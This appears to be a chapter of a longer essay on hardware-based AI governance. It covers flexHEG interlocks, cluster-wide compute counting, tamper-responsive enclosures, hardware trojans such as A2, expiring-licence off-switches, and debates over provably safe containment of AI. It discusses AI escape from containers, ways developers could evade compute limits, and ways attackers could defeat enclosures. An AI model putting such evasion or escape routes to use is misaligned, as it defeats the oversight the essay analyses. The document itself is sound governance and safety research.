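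The idea came from David Dalrymple, one of the four authors. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, asks for hardware that its owner can trust and that has no hidden surveillance channel. In the original version, chips would enforce internationally agreed rules entirely by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot determine whether a user searching a program for security holes means to repair or exploit them, and nobody can yet define "safe model" precisely enough for an automatic check. They also expect physical inspections, because nobody could justify complete trust in a new device before it had been widely used.

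The guarantee processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and enough computing power to check the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to repeat the work of one of its 192 main computing units. They compared several places to put the processor.

| Location | What it can observe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A controller on the AI chip | The chip's whole state | Outsiders cannot easily audit a proprietary design |
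| The memory stacks | Weights and intermediate results | Current memory has little or no programmable logic |
| The network card | Traffic to other servers, and possibly memory | Has to keep up with very fast traffic |
| The server's management module | Power use, and possibly memory | Lies off the main data path, so readings are easier to fake |

They favour the network card, because a third party could replace it without redesigning the AI chip. The replacement card can serve as an *interlock*, a component that data must pass through on its way in or out. The interlock encrypts outgoing data and controls the keys, so it determines which chips can work together. Building it requires little knowledge of the AI chip's internal design. But it can only monitor data that passes through the network card. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over separate links that bypass the network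 cards, so the interlock cannot monitor data moving between GPUs inside the rack.

Observing data is easier than deciding whether a job obeys a rule. Auditors could read detailed logs, but that would expose the developer's secrets. A program could instead classify jobs from their power use and traffic, though it would make some errors. Petrie and Aarne are most hopeful about a third method, in which the developer declares every operation and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample. If each chip reports ten operations a second at a kilobyte each, 100,000 chips produce a gigabyte of records per second, so the chips would have to summarise the records as they go.

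### Counting operations across many chips

A limit on training requires a count that covers the whole cluster, because each chip on its own performs only ordinary multiplications. Petrie and Aarne worked out such a count in detail.

1. Every chip is off long enough to lose its stored data, then starts again.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new identity number and sets its own count to zero.
3. As its chip works, the interlock adds to that count. It keeps a log of the counts of all chips whose results have reached it.
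4. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches the whole log.
5. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts, which is the more recent one.

If c(s) is the count listed for chip s, the number of operations that may have contributed to a result is

N = Σ c(s), summed over all chips in the log.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log now lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and counted its first 2,000 operations twice.

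The log takes up about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange. Sending it would still take about 0.3 milliseconds on the fastest network cards they describe, so frequent short messages would need a summary of the log instead.

A developer could evade the count by stopping a run, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. The interlock therefore records a hash of all incoming data. Larger amounts of data need either an auditor's signature or proof that the data existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and a total of 27 months of waiting between them.

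The interlock also has to measure how much its chip has computed. It can estimate this from the chip's performance counters, instructions or power draw. Multiplying the chip's top speed by the time elapsed gives an upper bound without trusting the chip, but it overcounts whenever the chip is idle. A developer could also get around the limit by training several models separately, each below the limit, and sending each question to the model best suited to answer it. Petrie and colleagues expect the models' smaller size to limit how capable such a system can be, and suggest setting thresholds with this in mind.

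### Their estimates of time and effort

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. Their own figures made this unlikely for guarantees built into the chip. They estimated one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering at the frontier. Even if a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, when they published, the two steps would have taken until about the end of 2028 at the earliest, and possibly until early 2033.

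Adding parts to existing servers could be faster, taking two to four years if the parts fit in easily. Petrie and Aarne estimated that this would cost $10 million to $100 million and divided the work as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure based on existing methods | 2–10 |
| Study of existing network cards and processors | 2–4 |
| Open design for a guarantee processor | 10–40 |
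| Language for describing AI jobs, with checks and translation tools | about 24 |
| Automatic checks of basic rules | 4 |
| More sophisticated rules | 10 or more |

The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, a few times the effort of the original seL4 proof. It does not include an enclosure that can resist a determined state. The prototype that Petrie and colleagues mention only measures a chip's power draw at high resolution, so most of the design remains untested. They are still confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

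### Enclosures that erase their secrets

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows that somebody has opened it. Seals and cameras like those used by nuclear inspectors may be enough where inspectors can visit and a violation does no irreversible harm before they arrive. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure reacts during the attack. Its walls contain a fine conducting mesh, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and unusual temperatures, and a battery keeps them running when mains power is off.

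When a tamper sensor triggers, the circuit erases the secret keys, a step called *zeroisation*. The circuit can erase a 256-bit key almost instantly, and encrypted weights are useless without it. Overwriting a terabyte of weights would give an attacker time to interrupt. Another design derives the key from tiny irregularities in the mesh, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to detect some attacks.

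Erasing keys protects secrets, but may leave a working chip that the attacker can use without restrictions. To prevent this, the enclosure has to destroy the chip too. As ways to do this, Petrie and Aarne list capacitors that release a damaging voltage, tiny built-in switches that permanently change the circuits, and a reactive coating that burns the surface.

AI chips are hard to seal because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and openings that let in air or coolant can also let in probes. The chips also break down often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unplanned interruptions. At that rate, a sealed enclosure with 72 chips would have a hardware problem about every five weeks. A restart fixes some of these problems, but for the rest the builder must include spare chips or let technicians open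 the enclosure.

The strongest enclosures on the market protect small cryptographic devices. In April 2025, four products held the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. The cost per device matters because an attacker may need to open only one enclosure to steal weights, but could need to open thousands to escape a limit on large training runs.

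Erasure also lets a saboteur who cannot steal the keys destroy them, and perhaps the chip as well, by drilling into the case. Petrie and colleagues keep the alarm circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the alarm remotely. But software affects the chip's temperature, so a hostile program might be able to trigger a heat sensor unless the threshold is higher than any program can reach. Less sensitive sensors cause fewer false alarms but let attackers do more without being detected. An operator can recover from lost keys by keeping backups elsewhere, but the backups need equal protection.

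### Circuits added at the factory

An enclosure offers little protection if the chip already contains a *hardware trojan*, a malicious change to its circuits. Most AI chip companies send their designs to another company's factory, where someone could add a trojan. In 2016, Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built one called A2 to show how small a trojan can be.

A2 is an analog circuit about the size of a single logic gate. Its capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and loses it when the wire stops switching. Ordinary programs seldom switch this wire often enough to have any effect. The attacker's program repeats an unusual sequence of instructions until the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold. The circuit then flips the bit that records whether a program has the operating system's privileges. Yang and colleagues had a processor made with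 this circuit, and the attack worked on it.

Normal testing is unlikely to reveal such a circuit, because the chip gives correct results until somebody triggers the circuit. Formal verification does not help either, since it covers the design and the trojan exists only in the silicon. An inspector can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph them and compare them with the design, but this destroys the chip. Inspection therefore gives only statistical evidence about the remaining chips, like the bound from clean sandbox runs. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an altered chip if the factory altered 1% of its chips, but only a 3% chance if it altered ten in 100,000. The inspector must then notice one extra gate among billions of transistors.

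A guarantee processor is easier to inspect than an AI chip because it can be much smaller and simpler. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and using the result that most of them produce, or using reprogrammable chips. The owner of a reprogrammable chip can rearrange its logic after manufacture, so a factory cannot easily predict which circuit to attack.

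In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival states could each supply a processor for the same device. The device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed, so a back door in one would not be enough to break the rules, but either state could disable the device. They also suggest nesting enclosures supplied by different states. Enclosures are harder to trust because physical defences are much less suited to formal proof than software, which is an obstacle to building "provably compliant hardware".

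### Who holds the switch

Cutting the power stops a machine regardless of its software, but somebody must be able to reach the breakers, including those for backup batteries and generators. A government or chipmaker that wants to stop chips in someone else's building needs another method.

An unwilling owner can block a stop command, so Petrie and colleagues consider expiring licences the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip stops unless a new licence arrives, so the owner gains nothing by blocking messages. However, a chip with a three-month licence may run for up to three months after the issuer decides to stop it. Shorter licences reduce this delay but must be delivered more often. An air-gapped site can receive them through an inward-pointing data diode. The chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot slow down. If it counts processor cycles instead, the owner can leave it idle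 and save the permitted cycles for later.

Whoever issues licences has great power over chip owners, and flexHEG can divide this power among several parties. If n parties have signing keys and the chip requires k signatures, any k parties can approve something and any n − k + 1 can block it. With five states and k = 4, two states are enough to block. This protects owners from new rules backed by only a bare majority, but two states could also shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign licences. A fairer arrangement might require many signatures for new rules and few for licences, though this would make it harder to stop a chip whose owner has allies among the signers.

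When its licence expires, the chip can also still allow a limited set of uses, such as work on small clusters. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. The protection is useful only if it is permanent, so nobody can reliably repair a loophole in it.

Chipmakers and buyers object to built-in switches. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer argued that kill switches and back doors would help hackers and hostile states and undermine trust in American technology. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether even location checks could serve as back doors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies it. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether other countries can accept the risks of chips that the United States could disable.

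The security objection is sound for a switch that depends on one key. A thief with that key could keep forbidden chips running, and an outage at the issuer could stop everyone's chips, including those at hospitals and power companies. Using several independent issuers reduces both dangers, as long as the chip accepts more than one combination of signatures. The objection applies much less to chips that only attest to their work, because nobody can use an attestation to turn them off.

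### Rules that rest on unproved mathematics

Most of these controls depend on cryptography. Without breaching the enclosure, someone who could forge the maker's signature could install firmware that doesn't enforce the rules, and someone who could forge the licence issuer's could renew licences indefinitely.

No law of physics rules out forging a signature, because the energy needed to try every key limits only attackers who guess. To prove that no faster method can exist, mathematicians would first have to prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, and no one has yet done so. Confidence in a signature scheme comes mainly from years of failed attempts to break it, which is evidence much like a sandbox's clean record. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for attackers more capable than those who have already tried.

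On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The statement does not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether any chip's start-up check is affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

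A company can replace a website's cryptography with a software update, but it can't update a key or checking program in a chip's permanent memory. Three days before the joint statement, the NSA warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update during a device's life (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). It told operators of national security systems to plan for replacing hardware where necessary (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ounsworth, 2025) calls the danger "Trust-Now-Forge-Later", in which the maker chooses at the factory which key to trust and an attacker learns to forge its signatures years later.

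The newer schemes also rest on unproved assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind several NIST standards. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. It recommended continuing the move to them, but expected the attack to improve.

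CIRG also encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. A chip that requires two such signatures on its firmware remains protected unless an attacker can forge both. One could be a hash-based signature, whose security depends on little more than the strength of a hash function. In slides, the NSA recommends this type for firmware and notes that roots of trust must switch early because they have to stay secure for the life of the hardware.

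## What complete physical understanding would require

Signature schemes and sealed enclosures both depend on unproven assumptions. Some researchers want to replace such assumptions with proofs that cover the physical device itself. For an AI system, escaping a container with such a proof would be as impossible as sending a signal faster than light. Whether anyone can build such a container depends on how much physics a proof about a real machine has to include.

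### The argument for provable hardware

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make the most ambitious case, roughly as follows.

1. However intelligent an AI system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.
2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
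3. A sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way, and a malicious one would use it.
4. An untrusted AI can supply the proofs, because checking them is cheap. One checker for the proof language Metamath is only 300 lines of Python.
5. People should therefore build hardware that acts only after it has checked a proof that the action is allowed.

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provable contract* for secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. They write that breaking a contract would be "provably physically impossible". *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware governed by a provable contract. A provably compliant GPU would run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets the GPU's specification. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then GPUs and the factories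 that make them.

They also expect the AI systems people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Other AI tools would have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. Containment does not need this step, because a contract that checks each action can treat the AI as a black box, as Moon and Varshney's proof does.

The first and fourth steps are sound. The second is much weaker than it looks.

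### What the completeness theorem covers

In logic, a *model* of some axioms is any mathematical structure in which they are all true. Let T be the axioms that describe a machine and S the safety property. Gödel's theorem states:

if S is true in every model of T, then T proves S.

If T does not prove S, then at least one structure satisfies T and violates S, but that structure need not be the real machine. Suppose T has an axiom that the pressure in a tank never rises, but none that gives the starting pressure. T cannot prove that the pressure stays below 10 bar, because a tank that starts at 50 bar also satisfies T. If the real tank starts at 2 bar, no attacker can exploit the missing proof. The engineer can prove the limit just by adding the starting pressure to the axioms.

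The opposite failure is more dangerous. T can prove S even though the machine violates S, because one of T's axioms is false of the machine. The row-hammer attack on memory chips exploits such a false axiom.

If T describes a finite machine completely, the second step is correct and does not need Gödel. One can list every state the machine can reach, and either some state on the list is unsafe or the list proves that none is. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, and the proof system being used may have no proof shorter than the list. In 1985, Armin Haken showed that *resolution*, a basic method of automated reasoning, needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a separate hole if there are only n holes. People can prove this in one line by counting, and stronger proof systems also have short proofs of it. A failed search for a proof may therefore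 be due more to the method than to any property of the machine.

Strict impossibility is also often the wrong property to prove. Provable contracts would check digital signatures, and for any file some string of bits is a valid signature. An attacker without the key could therefore forge one by guessing at random, though the chance is tiny. A proof can at best show that an attacker with a given amount of computing power has only a small probability of success, and for signatures even that rests on unproved mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro list better methods for proving bounds on probability among the open problems.

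### Fetzer's objection

Computer science had already seen a bitter dispute over whether a proof can guarantee what a machine will do. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proving programs correct was impossible even in theory. He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical cause whose effects people can learn only from experience, which never gives certainty.

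Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. In 1969, Hoare wrote that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. Barwise (1989) quoted the passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a review of the dispute. The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment", so Hoare's claim was conditional. Barwise replied that the missing words settled nothing, because "environment" can mean either a machine's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

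*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that the field had ever promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that absolute verification, which is conclusive, does not apply to physical systems, and that the relative verification that does apply to them is not conclusive. The two sides were closer on absolute guarantees than their tone suggests.

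Bevier, Smith and Young gave a more useful reply, which Barwise reports. They applied the argument to individual logic gates. They conceded that physical gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but held that the difference is small enough to ignore and that the purpose of verification is accurate prediction. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim of impossibility more literally. If a specification is true whatever happens, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it. This is correct, but such a specification requires nothing of the program, like the one that a language model left blank in Moon and Varshney's work.

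Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the objection succeeds only against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 team does not think so. Gerwin Klein, who works on the kernel, told Paulson that they still test the code the proofs assume is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what people intended. Fetzer (1990) came to a similar position, writing in a summary of the debate that the issue was how confident we need to be that a system will perform as intended, and that we cannot know whether it will without testing it.

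Testing can miss rare failures that an attacker could trigger on purpose. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Ordinary drivers would almost never meet this case, so Bevier, Smith and Young's reply is good enough for them, but an attacker would look for it. A rare mismatch between a gate and its description is therefore a serious problem if some program can deliberately trigger it, but hardly matters otherwise.

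Barwise accepted program verification as ordinary applied mathematics, as reliable as the fit between the model and the thing it models. Barwise's "Fallacy of Identification" is treating the two as identical, and Tegmark and Omohundro commit it when they apply their second step to a real machine. Barwise also thought the computer was much easier to model than its surroundings and users, because a good model of a user may have to include what that person believes, wants and can physically do.

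### Circuits that used more than their design

Two experiments with electronic circuits show how far a device can depart from its digital description. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes one that used a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip whose logic the user can rewire. A computer generated random configurations, loaded each one onto the chip, and measured how well it could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. It then bred new configurations from the best ones. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the circuit had no clock, which makes the task difficult, and no outside components.

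After thousands of generations the circuit worked. It occupied a block of ten by ten cells, and Thompson could hold the outputs of many of them constant without doing any harm. But the circuit worked less well when he did the same to certain other cells, even though no chain of connections led from them to the circuit's output. They must have influenced the rest by some other physical route, perhaps the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The design also worked less well on a different part of the same chip, although the digital description of the two parts was identical.

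In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a stranger case. They were trying to evolve an *oscillator*, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself, from transistors on a board with programmable switches. Some of the successful circuits worked as radio receivers instead. They picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's wiring serving as an aerial, and generated no wave of their own.

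Neither search used any knowledge of physics. Each only tried variants on real hardware and kept what scored well, which was enough to find effects that the designers' description left out. An AI system that can run experiments on its own machine could do the same with more insight. But both searches had freedoms that a program on an ordinary processor lacks. They could rewire the circuit, and no clock forced its signals to settle before the next step. Chip designers impose such restrictions so that the digital description will be true.

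### The dispute of 2024

In August 2024, Dickson raised Fetzer's objection again in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a reply to Tegmark and Omohundro. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so nobody should expect strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world soon. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, but that proof covered only errors in the program. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

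Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect the data. Researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro answered in the comments that people do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws that matter here. He cited *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, in which the physicist Sean Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The claim excludes black holes, the early universe and energies above 10¹¹ electronvolts, but a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Carroll holds that physicists now understand one level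 of physics within these limits, not that physics is nearly finished.

Two other commenters then took opposite sides. The first offered to bet against Carroll's claim. This commenter argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model implies for most everyday events, so a conflict between the model and those events could go unnoticed. Engineers use unrelated approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, take many of their numbers from experiments, and add large safety margins for what they cannot model. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure.

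The second commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, agreed with Omohundro about the laws of physics. Two very different measurements of the strength of electromagnetism agree to one part in a hundred million. A new effect strong enough to change how water freezes would almost certainly have shown up in precise experiments on atoms. Even this commenter probably agreed that formal verification would fail.

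One of the second commenter's examples, a semiconductor's *band gap*, applies directly to chips. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. For decades, the only practical way to calculate it from first principles underestimated it. The commenter took this as a sign of honesty, since nobody was adjusting the results to fit. For silicon, the usual version of the method gives about half the measured value of 1.1 electronvolts. The number of free electrons in pure silicon depends exponentially on the gap, so at room temperature this error would make the calculated number more than ten thousand times too large. Chip designers therefore use the measured gap. Omohundro was probably right that physicists know the relevant laws, and the first commenter was right that engineers do not derive their models from them.

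Omohundro had a better argument that does not depend on Carroll. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely fail, because engineers have precise design rules, tables of material properties and known limits within which the rules work. A proof checker could confirm that a new design follows the rules, but not that the rules keep bridges standing. The evidence for that is long experience, which includes few adversaries who could try a billion different loads to find the one that breaks the bridge.

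In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and quantum chemistry as well. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. He said a board of experts would approve a list of safe sequences, and the synthesis machine would refuse to make anything else. The proof would then not have to cover human biology, although the machine would also refuse harmless sequences that nobody had approved. The proof would still have to establish the physical claim that the machine makes only the sequence it has checked.

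### The laws

Proving from fundamental physics that a machine is safe would require the laws of nature, the machine's initial state, a feasible calculation and a specification of what counts as safe. Dickson and Omohundro spent most of their effort on the laws of nature, which are probably the least troublesome of the four.

The laws have to be mathematically well defined before anyone can prove theorems from them, and physicists used quantum field theory for decades without knowing whether it was. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that one important example, pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, is well defined in four dimensions. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and whether it is well defined had been an open question that forms half of a Millennium Prize problem. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling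 with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The committee added in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", is whether the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

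"Pure" means that the theory contains no matter. The Standard Model adds quarks, electrons and other particles, the weak force, electromagnetism and the Higgs field. The full theory still has no such foundation, and may never have one in exact form. In 2021, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that a simple theory related to the Higgs field, constructed in the standard way, describes particles that do not interact. Many physicists suspect a similar problem with electromagnetism, so they treat the Standard Model as an approximation that holds down to some very small distance.

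Chips depend on almost none of this. The strong force holds atomic nuclei together, but a transistor works by moving electrons and leaves the nuclei intact. The Schrödinger equation describes this motion well, and in 1951 Tosio Kato proved that it determines a unique future for all time for a system of electrons and nuclei. A proof about a chip could start from this equation, with small corrections for relativity.

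Carroll's claim does help with the last condition on the sealed computer, that no physical effect missing from the list carries information out. If a chip could signal through an unknown force strong enough to detect, physicists would very probably have noticed that force already. The possible carriers are then matter, electromagnetic fields, gravity, which is extremely weak for objects this small, and a few kinds of particle that ordinary computers do not emit in useful numbers. But an engineer with a complete list of carriers still has to find every way a program can modulate them to create a channel. Electromagnetic fields alone include light, radio, radiated heat and the ripple on a power cable.

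### The state and the calculation

An exact description of the machine's state is out of the question. The simplest quantum system has two levels, like an electron whose spin points up or down, and describing it takes two complex numbers called *amplitudes*. A group of n such systems needs one amplitude for every combination of ups and downs, or 2ⁿ in total. For 300 of them this is

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰.

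A full description of the quantum state of 300 two-state particles can require 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 20 billion amplitudes. A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² atoms, far more than 300. Nobody could measure its full state either, because measurement disturbs a quantum system and one copy never reveals all its amplitudes.

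The figure of 2³⁰⁰ applies to a general state, in which the parts may be entangled in any way. If they are not entangled, 600 amplitudes are enough. A circuit designer needs even less, usually just the range each voltage lies in. A proof can use such ranges if it covers every exact state within them.

Simulation would not be enough even with unlimited computing power, because simulating one program shows what that program does and a container has to hold for all of them. Omohundro pointed out that proofs can avoid simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with no friction or outside push. Its energy

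E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so the weight's distance x from its resting point can never exceed √(2E/k), however long it swings. The proof needs the energy but not the starting position. One commenter doubted that neural networks have any such neat simplification. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but held that people can still constrain it and prove that it stays within the constraints. A containment proof needs a quantity of this kind for the container: something that stays within limits whatever the program does. The cap on a computer's power supply is one example.

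### The specification

A proof also needs an exact statement of what must not happen. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no such statement can capture harm in general, and that safety should therefore rest partly on physical limits. The paper is a short outline of ongoing research.

The first part concerns an AI system that checks whether it has interpreted its own instructions correctly. Young simplifies the problem by giving each ambiguous term two possible meanings, and proves that deciding whether any consistent interpretation exists is *NP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Young calls this a provably intractable barrier, which is too strong because P ≠ NP is unproved. The result also describes the hardest cases, which may be rare in practice.

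The second part treats the truth about harm as a random variable O and the specification as another, I. H(O) is the uncertainty about harm in bits, and I(O; I) is the part of it that the specification removes. Young states that

I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context, and proposes the ratio of the two sides as a measure of alignment. Suppose that half of all actions are harmful and the rules classify 90% of actions correctly, with errors equally likely in both directions. H(O) is then 1 bit, I(O; I) is about 0.53 bits, and the ratio is 0.53.

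The inequality only restates that the specification leaves some uncertainty about O, because I(O; I) is defined as H(O) minus that uncertainty. The paper derives it from the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem that processing cannot add information, and from the premise that harm lies outside the system. The theorem alone allows the two sides to be equal, so the strict inequality depends on the second premise. That premise is plausible for harm, but it fails for "this DNA sequence is on the approved list" or "no more than 10 gigabytes left today", where the specification settles every case. Containment can use specifications of this kind, which is a large advantage over trying to define good behaviour.

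The third part proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker responds only to current. Young has not built a device and describes the framework as conceptual. The limits would have to work together, because a small force applied for long enough can produce a high speed. Limits on a robot's arm would not restrict the messages the robot sends.

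### Approximate models with proved error bounds

In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (August 2024), Omohundro announced a document on how proofs in formal physics and engineering relate to safety guarantees. Jobst Heitzig replied on the same mailing list that people can only prove things about a formal model. Since every model is wrong to some extent, he found it unclear what such a guarantee guarantees.

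Complete physical understanding of a device would require a bound on the error in our model of it. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's challenge problems is to treat the physical device as a computation, bound the error this introduces, and derive a practical bound on what the device can do. The proof would start above the level of quarks and link several models, each describing the machine more coarsely than the one below, and show that each is accurate enough for the next.

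| Link | What the link has to establish | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms to transistor | Current stays within a stated range | Manufacturers rely on measurements |
| Transistor to logic gate | Voltages stay within the ranges for 0 and 1 | Proofs for some small circuits |
| Gates to instruction set | The circuit does what the manual says | Proofs for several small processors |
| Instruction set to program | The program meets its specification | Proofs for seL4 and some other software |
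| Design to finished chip | This chip matches the design | Inspection and sampling |

Errors can grow along a calculation or die out. Suppose each step multiplies the error it receives by L and adds a new error of at most δ. After n steps the error is at most

δ × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If δ is one microvolt and L = 2, the bound after 20 steps is about one volt, which is as large as the signal in many chips. If L = ½, the bound stays below two microvolts for any number of steps.

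Digital circuits are built to behave like the second case. In TTL, an older family of 5-volt chips, a gate that sends a 0 puts out at most 0.4 volts, and the next gate accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A gate that sends a 1 puts out at least 2.4 volts, and the next gate accepts anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. Noise of less than 0.4 volts therefore cannot flip a bit, and each gate sends out a fresh signal within the output limits, so noise does not build up from gate to gate. By induction, the bits stay correct through any number of gates, as long as the supply voltage and temperature are in range and each gate has time to settle.

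This reduces a claim about every possible program to the claim that no program can create more than 0.4 volts of noise on any wire. An engineer can bound the noise by assuming all neighbouring wires switch at the worst possible moment. Row-hammer happens when a margin of this kind is too small for one unusual pattern of use.

Some failures remain possible in any design. When a signal arrives out of step with the clock, the circuit that receives it can hover between 0 and 1, and no circuit can be guaranteed to settle within a fixed time. The chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time, reaching about e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion, after 30 times the circuit's characteristic settling time. The guarantee for the whole machine is therefore a limit on its probability of failure, which is at most the sum of the probabilities that each link fails.

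Designing a circuit so that its behavior can be proved makes it somewhat less efficient. Thompson's search produced a highly efficient circuit because it could use every physical effect in the silicon, and clocks and voltage margins exist to suppress most of those effects. The lost efficiency hardly matters for a small device that only guards an exit.

### How far anyone has got

Nobody has completed the whole chain for any computer, but work on the upper links is well advanced. By 1989, the company Computational Logic had machine-checked proofs connecting a small compiler and operating system to the design of a simple processor. It later verified another processor, the FM9001, down to its list of gates and had it manufactured. In 2021, Andres Erbsen and colleagues at MIT proved a single theorem about a light that people switch on and off over a network. The theorem covers the program, compiler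 and processor together, which rules out errors where they meet. Like the FM9001 proof, it ends at the digital description of the hardware.

Mathematicians have proved some links between physical theories below the level of logic gates, but not in a form that an engineer could use. In 2025, Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the equations of fluid flow from the motion of colliding hard spheres. Their theorem holds in the limit as the number of spheres goes to infinity and their size goes to zero. It does not bound how far a real litre of coolant can depart from the equations, and it applies to thin gases, not to liquids.

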